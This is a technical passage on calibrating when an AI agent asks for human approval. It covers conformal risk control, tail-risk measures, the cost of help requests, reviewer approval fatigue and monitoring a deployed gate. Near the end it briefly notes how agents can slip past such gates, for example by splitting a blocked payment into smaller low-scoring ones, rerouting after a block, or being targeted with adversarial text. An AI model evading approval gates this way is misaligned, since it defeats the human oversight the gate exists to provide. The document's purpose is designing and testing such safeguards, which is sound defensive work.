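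The limit for a given weight is exact only if every harm has that weight and the harms use up the whole budget. The harms share one budget, so the three rates in the table can't all occur together. If the assistant lost payments in 0.4% of proposals, only 0.001 of the budget would remain, enough for moderate harm in 1% of proposals or minor harm in 10%.

Markov's inequality can be very loose compared with a bound computed from the individual losses. In *Quantile Risk Control*, Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022) looked for a loss level that an object-labelling model would not exceed on 90% of photographs. A method that bounds the average loss gave 0.968, barely below the maximum of 1. Markov's inequality gives about the same level, since the bound on the average was 0.097 and 0.097 / 0.1 = 0.97. A method that used the sorted losses directly gave 0.166. The levels in the test data were about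 0.15 and 0.13, respectively.

The 0.5% also depends on which outcome has a weight of 1. If the developer gives that weight to wiping the company's backups, and rates this as ten times worse than a lost payment, a lost payment has a weight of 0.1. Unless the developer also divides the budget by 10, the limit on lost payments or worse rises from 0.5% to 5%, and the 0.5% applies only to wiped backups. Anyone who states a risk budget should therefore also state the worst outcome on the scale.

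Even a 0.5% limit can allow many lost payments. With 10,000 proposals a month, it allows an expected 50. At the rate in the log for τ = 0.6, about 20 payments would be lost each month.

### Rates per proposal, per executed action and per episode

The 0.5% is a share of all proposals, including those where the assistant asks for help. At τ = 0.2, the assistant asks for help on 450 of the 999 proposals and carries out the other 549. Five severe harms would be 0.5% of all proposals but 0.9% of those carried out. In general, if the assistant carries out a fraction a of the proposals, severe harm can occur in up to α/a of those it carries out.

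The rate per proposal is right for predicting the monthly total, but someone who learns that the assistant has just paid a bill without asking needs the rate per executed action.

When the limit applies to each action, the risk of severe harm also adds up over an episode. With 20 proposed actions per episode and a 0.5% chance of severe harm in each, up to 10% of episodes can include a severe harm. If severe harms are independent, the assistant is more likely than not to lose a payment within its first 139 proposed actions, or about seven episodes.

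Calibrating on whole episodes avoids this, because the inequality then limits the share of episodes with a loss of v or more. But what a loss of 1 means depends on how the developer combines harms. With a capped sum, ten internal documents sent to the wrong colleagues produce the same loss as one lost payment, so the 0.5% limit applies to the two kinds of episode combined.

The actual rate in a particular month can exceed any of these rates. Yu and colleagues note that individual batches of episodes can exceed the budget even though the guarantee holds. If each of 10,000 proposals a month independently had a 0.5% chance of causing a lost payment, the assistant would lose more than 60 payments in about 7% of months.

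### Tasks with more risk than the average

Average loss can also stay within the limit while the loss on some kinds of task is far above it. Shahid (2026), in *When Calibration Fails the Vulnerable Hospital*, found this kind of gap in brain-tumour scans from 1,251 patients at 20 institutions. A single threshold, calibrated on the pooled data with conformal risk control, kept the share of missed tumour within the target on average across the institutions. However, the share exceeded the target at 40% of them, by 7.8 percentage points at the worst one.

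An average over all of the office assistant's proposals can hide a high rate of severe harm in a rare task, just as it can for a rare argument in a tool call. If payments make up 5% of proposals and only payments can cause severe harm, an overall severe-harm rate of 0.5% allows one payment in ten to go to a stranger's account. A customer who uses the assistant mainly to pay bills would face a much higher risk than average.

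The direct remedy is to calibrate each group separately. Snell and colleagues did this for two groups of nursery-school applicants, divided by their families' finances, using 500 validation cases from each. This works when the developer can name the groups in advance and each has enough cases. If a group is not calibrated separately, the limit still covers it only as part of a larger average.

### A separate budget for severe harm

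A developer who cares most about lost payments can limit them directly with an extra loss, which is 1 if the assistant carries out a severely harmful action and 0 otherwise. Like the harm loss, it never falls when the threshold rises, so conformal risk control applies to it. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that several such limits hold at the same time if the developer calibrates a threshold for each and uses the most cautious one.

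Suppose the developer keeps the general budget of 0.005 and adds a limit of 0.2% on severe harm. The log contains one severe harm at τ = 0.4, so the result there is (1 + 1) / 1,000 = 0.002, which meets the limit exactly. At τ = 0.6 the result is 0.003, which exceeds it. The assistant therefore uses 0.4 instead of the 0.6 that the general budget alone would allow, and makes 250 help requests on the log instead of 140.

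A tighter general budget can provide the same protection, but minor harms then use up part of it. By Markov's inequality, limiting severe harm to 0.1% this way requires a general budget of 0.001. No threshold in the table meets that budget, since even τ = 0.2 gives 0.00114. A separate 0.1% limit on severe harm is met at τ = 0.2, where the log contains no severe harms and the result is exactly 0.001.

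The developer can learn little about this particular log from that pass, however, because conformal risk control limits only the average loss over possible logs. If severe harm occurred in 0.3% of proposals, about 5% of logs with 999 independent cases would contain none. The developer can therefore conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is at most about 0.3%, or 30 lost payments a month.

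To certify a limit of 0.1% with 95% confidence, the developer needs 2,995 cases without any severe harm at the chosen threshold. If the log contains one severe harm, the developer needs about 4,700 cases, and if it contains two, about 6,300. A limit of one expected lost payment a month, or 0.01%, requires about 30,000 cases without severe harm, which is three months of proposals.

A developer should also expect to need more than the minimum of 2,995 cases. Suppose the assistant's true rate of severe harm is 0.05%, half of what the limit allows. A log of 2,995 cases would then have only a 22% chance of containing no severe harm, so an assistant that is safe enough would usually fail the test.

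### Quantiles and the average of the worst cases

Angelopoulos and colleagues also show that limiting how often a loss exceeds some level is the same as limiting a quantile. If at most 0.2% of proposals may cause severe harm, then the 99.8% quantile of the office assistant's loss is at most 0.1, the weight of moderate harm. In finance, this quantile is called value-at-risk (VaR). For a level β, it is the smallest loss that the assistant stays at or below with probability at least β:

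VaR_β = min{x : P(L ≤ x) ≥ β}

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst 1 − β of cases, found by averaging the quantiles above β:

CVaR_β = 1/(1 − β) · ∫ VaR_u du, for u from β to 1

The table gives both measures for the log, with β = 99%. The worst 1% is about ten proposals.

| Threshold τ | Severe harms | Average loss | 99% VaR | 99% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.00014 | 0 | 0.014 |
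| 0.4 | 1 | 0.0015 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.0031 | 0.1 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.0058 | 0.1 | 0.46 |
| 1.0 | 6 | 0.0086 | 0.1 | 0.64 |

Between τ = 0.6 and τ = 1.0, the number of severe harms triples and the CVaR more than doubles, but the VaR stays at 0.1. VaR is a quantile, so it ignores how bad the losses beyond it are. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) prefer CVaR for this reason in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*.

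A limit on CVaR also limits how often severe harm can occur. If the 99% CVaR is at most 0.2, severe harm can occur in at most 0.2 × 1% = 0.2% of proposals. Minor harms count less toward this limit than toward a limit on the average. At τ = 0.4, for example, seven of the 12 minor harms fall outside the worst 1% and don't count.

But CVaR gives no information beyond the average loss if harm is rarer than the share of cases CVaR averages over. At τ = 0.2, only five proposals cause harm, and all of them are in the worst 1%, so the CVaR is 100 times the average loss. With β = 90%, a common choice in experiments, this happens at every threshold in the table, because even an assistant that never asks causes harm in only 8.6% of proposals. Limiting the 90% CVaR to 0.05 would be the same as limiting the average loss to 0.005.

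Spectral risk is a more general measure that averages all the quantiles, with weights that never decrease towards the worst cases:

ρ = ∫ φ(u) · VaR_u du, for u from 0 to 1

The weights φ(u) must be nonnegative and integrate to 1. Equal weights give the average loss, and spreading all the weight evenly over the quantiles above β gives CVaR. A user can also mix the two, for example by putting 95% of the weight on the average and 5% on the 90% CVaR. On the office log, this mixture is 1.45 times the average loss at every threshold, so using it would also only rescale the budget.

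These measures are probably most useful when severity varies continuously, as with sums of money, and the user cares about the size of large losses as well as how often they occur. When severity has three grades, a separate limit on the top grade is easier to explain and has much the same effect.

### Calibrating a tail measure

The average loss in the worst 1% of the log is only an estimate, so a guarantee needs a margin for sampling error. Snell and colleagues obtain one by bounding the whole distribution of losses. They sort the calibration losses and compute, for each one, a lower bound on the share of future cases with a loss no higher than that. All these bounds hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The user can therefore look at the VaR, the CVaR or another quantile-based measure afterwards without raising the failure probability above δ.

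This flexibility makes the bounds conservative. In the photograph experiment, the best bound on the average loss in the worst 10% of cases was 0.419, about twice the 0.207 observed in the test data.

Chen and colleagues reduce the margin by estimating how much one chosen measure varies from sample to sample. Their system resembles a gate because it declines to answer when no reply has a low enough toxicity score, and declining counts as zero harm. They used the language model Llama 2 7B to generate 40 replies to each of 10,000 prompts, and calibrated on 60% of the prompts. Their method kept the CVaR of toxicity within its targets on the remaining prompts, and needed fewer attempts per accepted reply than the more cautious bounds. They used a second toxicity model in place of human raters, so the test does not show how well the method works with human judgements.

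Chen and colleagues' main theorem holds only in the limit of a very large calibration set, although they describe their guarantee as valid for finite samples. The theorem also assumes that losses vary continuously, which rules out a harm loss with only four possible values. In *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested the method with only 200 calibration cases and a limit of 0.4 on the average loss in the worst 20% of cases. The method met the limit in about 84% of trials on each of three tasks, short of the required 90%.

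Shi and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need a large calibration set:

1. Sort the n calibration losses, which divide the range of possible losses into n + 1 bins.
2. Consider a batch of m future cases. If all the cases are independent draws from one distribution, every way of dividing the m cases among the bins is equally likely.
3. Give each future case the highest loss in its bin, and compute the CVaR or another tail measure for the batch.
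4. Choose the most permissive setting at which at least 1 − δ of the possible divisions keep that measure within the limit.

In the same tests, this method met the CVaR limit in 92.5% to 95.9% of trials. The best of the older bounds met the limit in every trial, but its prediction sets were about twice as large. The guarantee covers a batch of m cases, and m can be chosen. The tests used 500, and the office developer could use the number of proposals in a month. An appendix extends the guarantee to tied losses. This extension is necessary for a harm loss because most proposals have a loss of zero.

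The method can also limit the expected value of a tail measure, without requiring the user to choose a failure probability. Angelopoulos and colleagues had left open whether this was possible for CVaR. The method reduces to conformal risk control when the batch contains one case and the measure is the average loss.

*Spectral Conformal Risk Control* (Esfeh, Yan and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for any spectral risk. It builds on *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (2025), which describes the full range of average losses plausible given the log, instead of a single estimate. The calculation gives random weights to the sorted losses and to one extra case with the worst possible loss. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (Lou and Luo, 2026) explains that averaging over the random weights reproduces conformal risk control, while requiring most of the weighted sums to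 be within the limit gives a guarantee with a chosen failure rate.

The theorem in the supplement to *Spectral Conformal Risk Control* covers only failures caused by simulation error, which the experiments limited to 0.1%. But an unlucky calibration set can also cause failure, as with any method that learns from a finite log. The separate failure probability δ, which was 5%, is therefore the one for a user to rely on. In one test that calibrated 16 groups of photographs together, the risk exceeded its limit in 2.6% of trials, which is within the 5% but well above 0.1%.

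The tests also show that tail control can make prediction sets much larger. When the system CLIP labelled ImageNet photographs, ordinary prediction sets contained the right label 92.8% of the time and averaged 4.8 labels. Controlling the 90% CVaR raised these figures to 99.5% and 101 labels. The loss was 1 if the set missed the right label and 0 otherwise, so a 10% limit on the CVaR was the same as a 1% limit on misses. Much of the increase in set size therefore comes from requiring a miss rate ten times lower.

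In another ImageNet test with a target of 1%, the spectral method's sets contained nearly all 1,000 classes, compared with about 79 to 131 under conformal risk control. More calibration data did not shrink the sets, even when the method controlled only the average loss. With a different confidence score and 5,000 calibration images, the sets averaged 51 classes for the mixture of average loss and CVaR, and 25 for ordinary conformal prediction. The score or the list of candidate thresholds is probably part of the reason for the very large sets, so they are not a reliable measure of how much tail control enlarges sets in general.

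Nobody appears to have tested any of these methods on the harm done by an agent that acts.

### Harms that the log does not contain

A tail measure computed from a log can't account for severe harms that the log doesn't contain. At τ = 0.2, the office log contains no severe harm, and its 99% CVaR, the average loss in the worst 1% of cases, is 0.014. But a severe harm rate of 0.3% is still possible at 95% confidence, and would by itself add 0.3 to that average. A bound that holds for every possible distribution of losses must therefore be about 0.3 or higher, more than 20 times the logged CVaR.

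Each method treats any loss larger than those in the log as the maximum possible loss. Conformal risk control adds one case with the maximum loss B. Snell and colleagues assign the maximum to the share of cases that their bounds don't account for, and Shi and colleagues assign it to future cases in the top bin. Esfeh and colleagues add the maximum to the sorted list of losses.

A limit on a tail measure, like a limit on the average, covers only outcomes with a loss of at most B. If wiping the backups is possible and has a weight of 10, the same 0.3% would add 3 to the CVaR instead of 0.3.

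Knowing which actions can cause severe harm helps because the developer can concentrate on labelling those. Suppose only payments can cause severe harm and they make up 5% of proposals. A limit of 0.1% of all proposals then equals 2% of payments. Certifying that limit with 95% confidence takes 149 randomly chosen payments without severe harm. A mixed log of 2,995 proposals would contain about 150 payments, so the developer needs just as many payments but can skip labelling the other 2,845 or so proposals. The calculation fails if the assistant can cause severe harm in some other way, so the developer would have to restrict the assistant's permissions to rule that out.

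## Setting the cost of unneeded help requests

To decide whether a help request is worth making, the developer has to compare its cost with the harm it might prevent, because a harm budget alone isn't enough to decide this.

### The cost-ratio rule

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that can decline to answer. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, give a general form of this rule, in which the system declines when the expected loss of its best available answer is higher than the fixed cost of declining.

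For an agent, declining means asking for help. If an action does harm with probability p, the harm costs C and a request costs c, the agent should ask when

p · C > c

Suppose a help request takes two minutes from someone whose time costs $60 an hour, so its cost c is $2. If a wrong payment costs $2,000, the agent should ask when the probability of error is above 2/2,000, or 0.1%. If a misfiled document costs $5 to fix, the agent should ask only when the probability of error is above 2/5, or 40%.

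The rule also works on the harm-loss scale, where the penalty for a request is a fraction of the worst harm. With a penalty of 0.02, the agent in the *CASEL* example runs the search, which has an expected loss of 0.01, but asks for help with the transfer, which has an expected loss of 0.18. If the risk score is the expected harm, the best threshold τ equals the penalty for a request.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applies similar reasoning to LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut could open the calendar, ask whether the user wanted it, or do nothing. Horvitz gives each outcome a utility from 0 to 1 and chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Suppose opening the calendar is worth 1 if the user wants it and 0 if not, doing nothing is worth 0.2 if the user wants it and 1 if not, and asking is worth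 0.8 either way. The program should then open the calendar if the probability that the user wants it is above 80%, do nothing if it is below 25%, and ask in between.

The utilities can change from moment to moment. Horvitz notes that an unwanted service does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, and that failing to act does more harm when the user is in a hurry. LookOut waited longer before offering help with a long message, because users took longer to read it. An agent could save its less urgent questions for a break in the user's work.

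### Why a price needs calibrated probabilities

The cost-ratio rule works well only if the probabilities it uses are accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and refusals when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate.

Errors in the estimated probability of a mistake matter most when the stakes are high. Suppose a model estimates a 0.05% chance of error for payments that actually go wrong 1% of the time. The agent would make them without asking, accepting an expected loss of $20 to save a $2 request. For the $5 document, acting on an estimate of 35% when the truth is 45% costs only 25 cents more on average than asking. Small probabilities are also the hardest to check, because certifying them takes thousands of cases.

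A risk budget avoids this problem because conformal risk control chooses the threshold from the harm recorded in the log, whatever the scores mean. If every score were ten times too high, the threshold would also be ten times higher, and the gate would make the same decisions. Franc and colleagues show that the order of the scores is enough to build the best rule for a given limit.

### Three ways to set the cost

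A developer can assign a penalty to each help request, minimise requests subject to a limit on harm, or minimise harm subject to a limit on the help rate. Franc and colleagues prove that all three lead to the same kind of rule, a threshold on expected loss. They average the loss over accepted cases only, but the same reasoning applies to an average over all proposals, because an agent with a limit on harm can act most often by choosing the actions with the least expected harm. The methods differ in what the developer has to know and in what happens when the agent changes.

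Assigning a cost to each help request requires measuring harm and help in the same unit, which is difficult when the harm is a leaked salary list and the help takes two minutes of someone's time. *MOBA* (2019), a paper on classifiers that may abstain, similarly notes that minimising total cost requires the costs of correct answers, errors and abstentions, while capping abstentions requires only the costs of errors.

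A harm budget requires severity weights but no numerical penalty for help requests. If the agent gets worse, recalibration lowers the threshold and the agent asks for help more often.

A cap on help requests suits a team with fixed reviewing hours. On the office log, a 20% cap allows 199 requests, so the developer could choose τ = 0.6, which results in 140. But if the agent gets worse, harm can still grow while the cap keeps the workload steady. It is therefore safer to use a cap alongside a harm budget, for example as the second risk in Learn then Test.

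### The price that a budget implies

Horvitz points out that anyone who sets a threshold directly assumes some set of utilities, even without stating them. A risk budget also implies how many extra help requests the developer will accept to avoid one unit of harm, and the developer can work out this number from the log. For each threshold, the fourth column of the table divides the extra requests by the harm avoided, both relative to the next threshold up.

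| Threshold τ | Help requests | Summed harm loss | Extra requests per unit of harm avoided | Total cost at 1/50 per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 450 | 0.14 | 145 | 9.14 |
| 0.4 | 250 | 1.52 | 72 | 6.52 |
| 0.6 | 140 | 3.05 | 29 | 5.85 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 5.8 | 21 | 7.00 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 8.6 | – | 8.60 |

Lowering τ from 0.8 to 0.6, for example, adds 80 requests and avoids 2.75 units of harm, where one unit is one severe harm, such as a lost payment. That is about 29 requests per unit. Each further reduction in τ requires more requests per unit of harm avoided because the gate has already stopped the most suspicious actions.

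With a budget of 0.005, conformal risk control selected τ = 0.6. Of the five thresholds, this one has the lowest total cost only if avoiding one severe harm is worth between 29 and 72 requests. If a lost payment costs $2,000, the budget is therefore appropriate only if a request costs between $28 and $69. A developer who thinks a request costs $2 should be willing to make 1,000 requests to avoid one lost payment, and should choose τ = 0.2. Conformal risk control would select that threshold with any budget from 0.00114 to just under 0.00252. If a request costs $2, a budget of 0.005 is appropriate only if a severe harm costs roughly $58 to $144.

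These estimates of requests per unit of harm prevented are rough because they depend on so few severe harms. Moving the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 stops one lost payment, at 72 requests per unit. If it had stopped none, the figure would have been 208, and if it had stopped two, 43. The calculation can reveal a budget that is wrong by a factor of ten, but it is too rough for choosing between neighbouring thresholds. A developer who changes the budget as a result should then calibrate on a fresh log.

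### Harm and help in one loss

A developer who has a price may want to control the total cost instead of harm alone. For a request price c, the loss in each case would be

L(τ) = w · 1{s ≤ τ} + c · 1{s > τ}

When each help request costs 1/50, the total cost in the last column of the table falls from 9.14 to 5.85 as τ rises to 0.6, then climbs to 8.60 as τ rises further. Raising τ makes the agent ask for help less often, which avoids unneeded requests but also allows more harmful actions.

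Including the cost of unneeded help requests in the loss breaks the proof of conformal risk control, because lowering the threshold can then raise the loss. Asking every time is also no longer a safe fallback, since it costs 0.02 per proposal. A budget of at least 0.02 would allow that fallback but would not rule out any threshold in the table, because they all have an average total cost below 0.01.

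One fix is to replace each loss with its highest value across all thresholds at least as cautious, so that it never falls as τ rises. For a gate, however, the new loss is at least c whether or not the agent asks. Acting alone then no longer avoids c, which defeats the purpose of including it.

*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* instead keeps the loss as it is and adds an allowance for the chance of picking a threshold that only looks good. With m candidate thresholds and n independent cases, the expected loss is at most α + D, where

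D = B · √(ln(2m) / 2n) + B / (2√(2n · ln(2m)))

The theorem requires a fallback threshold whose expected loss is within the budget. With five thresholds and 999 cases, D is 0.041, about twice the loss from always asking, so the bound is useless here. Reducing D to 0.001 would take about 1.7 million cases. The paper proves that the standard rule can't avoid an excess of this order in the worst case. It also gives a version that uses the variance of the losses. This version would probably do better on the office log because most losses there are close to zero.

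The standard rule can do much better in practice than the worst case. In a test on photographs, the loss combined missed objects with a penalty for listing too many, much as an agent's loss can combine harm with help requests. The standard rule's average loss stayed close to its target of 0.33, though it exceeded the target in about 48% of random splits. Subtracting D from the target reduced that share to about 1%, but the average list grew from 5.1 objects to 8.7.

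*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* estimates the allowance from the data. The developer resamples the log many times, removes each case in turn, and measures how much the loss on the removed case changes when the threshold is chosen without it. The developer then subtracts the average change, β, from the budget. In a test where a model could decline to label photographs, with 1,000 calibration cases and a target accuracy of 90% on the photographs it labelled, β was 0.006. Subtracting it raised accuracy from just below 90% to just above.

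An allowance of 0.006 would use up the whole office budget, but β depends on the problem and was only about 0.00007 for a smoother loss on medical images. The theorem also assumes that the developer knows β, and nobody has yet proved a guarantee for the resampled estimate.

For a gate, handling the two goals separately is simpler. The developer can find the threshold with the lowest total cost, find the highest threshold that meets the harm budget, and use the lower of the two. The limit on expected harm still holds, even if both thresholds come from the same log, because lowering τ never increases the harm loss.

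### When reviewers miss the harm

All this assumes that asking prevents the harm. If reviewers approve a fraction ρ of the harmful actions they see, the summed loss is the harm the gate lets through plus ρ times the rest of the 8.6 units. That sum must be no more than 4 to meet the budget of 0.005.

| Threshold τ | Summed loss, ρ = 0 | Summed loss, ρ = 10% | Summed loss, ρ = 20% | Highest ρ that meets the budget |
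|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 1.83 | 46% |
| 0.4 | 1.52 | 2.23 | 2.94 | 35% |
| 0.6 | 3.05 | 3.61 | 4.16 | 17% |
| 0.8 | 5.80 | 6.08 | 6.36 | None |

If reviewers pass 10% of harmful actions, τ = 0.6 still meets the budget. If they pass 20%, it doesn't, and the developer has to use τ = 0.4. Above about 47%, even asking every time exceeds the budget. Conformal risk control also needs a completely safe setting, and there isn't one when reviewers make mistakes. Learn then Test doesn't need such a setting, but it may not certify any threshold.

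Reviewer error makes the cost-ratio rule call for fewer requests, whereas a budget requires more to make up for the missed errors. If reviewers miss a fraction ρ of errors, a request prevents only a fraction 1 − ρ of the harm, so it is worth making when p · C · (1 − ρ) > c. For the $2,000 payment, the cut-off rises from 0.1% to 0.125% if reviewers miss 20% of errors. When the two rules disagree strongly, improving the review or blocking the action is probably better than moving the threshold.

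Reviewers may also become less careful as requests pile up. If they approve 20% of harmful actions when they see 250 requests (τ = 0.4) but 40% when they see 450 (τ = 0.2), the summed loss rises from 2.94 to 3.52. Asking more often would then cause more harm, and the loss would violate the monotonicity condition.

### Evidence of approval fatigue

The best evidence comes from Claude Code, a programming agent that used to ask users for permission before running most commands by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

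No threshold on the office log can come close to compensating for a reviewer who misses 86% of harmful actions. But the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also makes the classifier that did very well in the comparison.

Figures from real use fit the idea that people examine an occasional substantial question more carefully than a stream of small ones. Users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them. Neither figure is an error rate, since most commands are probably safe and people reject plans for many reasons.

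Too many requests can also lead users to turn the gate off, and then even a threshold that looks cautious on the log doesn't protect them. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

Anthropic also graded real sessions for harm on a scale from 0, for a fully reversible local action, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly asked for. Users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap. The scale is a rare example of graded severity for a deployed agent, but Anthropic used it to compare the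 modes, not to calibrate a threshold.

A developer can measure ρ by planting harmful proposals among real requests and ensuring that approving one has no effect. If reviewers catch all of 17 independent plants, the developer can be 95% confident that they miss less than 17%, the limit for τ = 0.6. The developer should spread the plants over long sessions and keep the help rate the same as in normal use.

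### What to charge for a request

There is much less evidence on what an interruption costs. Anthropic found that, in organisations that adopted auto mode, people who used it completed about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes) than other users. But keener or more experienced programmers may have been more likely to use it, and converting the figure into a cost per help request would require knowing how many of those requests auto mode prevented. Until the cost is measured directly, time spent multiplied by wages is a reasonable starting point, though it leaves out the effort of getting back to work.

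A needless stop is less disruptive if the agent can recover without help. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent usually finds another way when an action is blocked. The system turns to a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so a false alarm usually means one retry.

Whether the classifier should use a second stage depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed dangerous action. The fast first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a second stage that reasons about the flagged actions cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the second stage is worthwhile only when a miss is less than about 780 times as bad as a false alarm. That threshold is very uncertain because the miss rates come from only 52 dangerous actions.

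In *A Regime Theory of Controller Class Selection for LLM Action Decisions*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026) study systems that can answer a question, gather context first, pass the question to a larger model, or abstain. The loss adds 1 for a wrong answer, up to 1 for unsupported content, and 0.05 times the computing cost. Abstaining has a loss of exactly 1, about the same as a wrong answer with no unsupported content.

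At that setting, abstaining from every question was the best single policy on HallusionBench, a test of whether models misread images. The model answered 67% of the questions correctly, but the penalty for unsupported content raised its average loss to 1.085. On A-OKVQA, another set of questions about images, always answering had an average loss of only 0.414.

Jiang and colleagues also derive the share of wrong answers above which abstaining pays:

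(L_a − L_r) / (L_w − L_r)

Here L_a, L_r and L_w are the average losses for abstaining, answering correctly and answering wrongly. With the reported figures, the break-even point is about 25% on HallusionBench and 63% on A-OKVQA, although the penalty for abstaining is the same on both. For a gate where harmless actions have zero loss, the formula reduces to c/C, the cost-ratio rule.

A loss of 1 may suit a system that leaves the user with no answer, but it is far too high when a colleague can answer the question in two minutes. On the office assistant's scale, it would make one request as bad as one lost payment, and the assistant should then never ask.

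Even with the right penalty for unneeded help requests, a short log may have too few examples to support deciding each case separately. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems, Jiang and colleagues estimated that a case-by-case rule needed about 1,900 examples, and they had 203. That rule did slightly worse than always answering, with a loss of 0.755 against 0.752. A simpler rule that sorted the problems into a few groups and chose one action per group did better, with a loss of 0.720. For an agent, a rule such as "ask before every payment" may likewise be more reliable than applying a penalty to individual scores.

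### Which requests count as unneeded

You can't tell from the help rate alone whether an agent asks too much, because some tasks call for a question. Liang and colleagues count several kinds of mistake separately. The overask rate is the share of clear instructions on which the robot asks anyway. The overstep rate is the share of confident choices that are wrong. To assess the questions themselves, they check whether the robot offers exactly the valid options, and whether it offers any that don't fit the instruction. If someone asks for a soda and the robot offers Coke, Sprite and an apple, it is right to ask but shouldn't include the apple.

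The table compares KnowNo with two versions of their own planner, which looks up worked examples before it decides.

| Measure | KnowNo | Their planner, conformal | Their planner, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help rate | 77.5% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| Overask rate | 51.3% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| Overstep rate | 35.3% | 21.6% | 3.8% |
| Exactly the valid options | 37.5% | 58.0% | 93.0% |
| Options that don't fit the instruction | 51.0% | 27.5% | 5.5% |

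The direct version asked for help more often than the conformal one, but never when the instruction was clear. Choosing the planner with the lower help rate would mean choosing the conformal version, even though it asks more needless questions. However, the direct version has no guarantee of success, so it could do worse on other tasks.

A gate's request for help is unneeded if the proposed action would have been harmless. The office log contains 86 harmful proposals and 913 harmless ones, so the developer can count both needed and unneeded requests.

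| Threshold τ | Help requests | Requests that stop harm | Unneeded requests | Share of harmless proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 450 | 81 | 369 | 40% |
| 0.4 | 250 | 69 | 181 | 20% |
| 0.6 | 140 | 51 | 89 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 60 | 28 | 32 | 4% |

The last column is the closest equivalent to the overask rate, and CORA's interruption rate on harmless tasks is a similar measure. Lowering τ from 0.4 to 0.2 adds 200 help requests, 188 of them unneeded.

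An unneeded request can still be worth making. If a $2,000 payment has a 1% chance of being wrong, a $2 request is well worth making, even though 99 out of 100 such requests turn out to be unneeded. A request that prevents harm can also cost more than it saves. At τ = 0.6, 35 of the 51 requests that stop harm prevent only a minor one, with a weight of 0.01, which is half the cost of a request at 1/50. Counting unneeded requests therefore has the same weakness as counting errors, and the developer should compare the total cost of the requests with the total harm they prevent.

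Once the agent is in use, someone has to check a random sample of approved actions afterwards to count unneeded requests accurately. Approval doesn't show that a request was unneeded. 86% of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command, and counting every approved request as unneeded would have included all of those requests.

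## Checking that the guarantee still holds in use

The office assistant's threshold is valid only for future proposals that are exchangeable with the 999 in its log. Several ordinary changes can break this exchangeability.

| Change | What no longer matches the log | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| New tools or users | The mix of tasks, or whole kinds of task | Tool names missing from the log, or a different help rate |
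| A new model | The actions it proposes and the mistakes it makes | Different risk scores on the same tasks |
| Adversarial text | Attackers look for harmful actions with low scores | More harm at the same help rate |
| Correlated actions | The number of independent cases | Harms bunched in a few episodes |
| A gate or helper that gives feedback | What the agent does next | Rejected proposals that return in another form |

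The help rate is the easiest sign to monitor because it needs no labels. At τ = 0.6, the assistant asked for help on 14% of the proposals in the log. If nothing has changed and proposals are independent, the rate in the next 1,000 has about a 95% chance of falling between 11% and 17%. A rate outside that range is a good reason to recalibrate.

A steady help rate is weaker evidence, because harm can increase while the scores stay the same. Detecting that requires labels, and it takes longer when the harm is rare. The log contains two lost payments at τ = 0.6. If the true rate of lost payments doubled from 0.2% to 0.4%, there would still be a 24% chance of seeing two or fewer in the next 1,000 proposals.

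Correlated actions are a problem from the start. If the 999 proposals came from 50 episodes, and each episode went well or badly as a whole, the log would hold about as much evidence as 50 independent cases. That is too little to support a budget stricter than 1/51, or about 2%. In the data that Rahman and colleagues used, each episode had at most one attacked argument per role, so correlation inflated only the count of harmless arguments. That inflation can still make a bound with a failure probability too optimistic.

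### When a replayed log matches live use

CARB sets its threshold by replaying old episodes and stopping each one where the gate would have stopped it. Yu and colleagues prove that this gives the same stopped prefix, and so the same loss, as running the gate live under four conditions:

1. Both runs start from the same state, and chance plays out the same way in the agent and its environment.
2. The gate's rules are fixed, and any randomness in them also plays out the same way.
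3. Until its first rejection, the gate sends the agent no messages and changes nothing in the environment.
4. The gate sees the same information in both runs.

No live run repeats an old one exactly, so the first two conditions let us compare the runs as if random events turned out the same in both. The proof starts with the first proposal, which is the same in both runs and so gets the same score and the same decision. If the gate accepts it, the result is the same too, and so is the second proposal. This continues until the first rejection, when both runs stop.

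Warnings and edited prompts break the third condition. If the gate warns the assistant that a payment looks risky but lets it continue, the assistant may behave differently from then on, and the old log doesn't contain that behaviour. If the assistant can retry after a block, the episode continues past the point where the replay ends. The assistant might split a blocked payment into two smaller ones with lower risk scores. CORA's second model can tell the agent to think again, and Claude Code's agent usually looks for another way after a block, so replaying ungated logs would not be enough for either system. Yu and colleagues conclude that such a gate needs episodes recorded with its warnings and retries in place.

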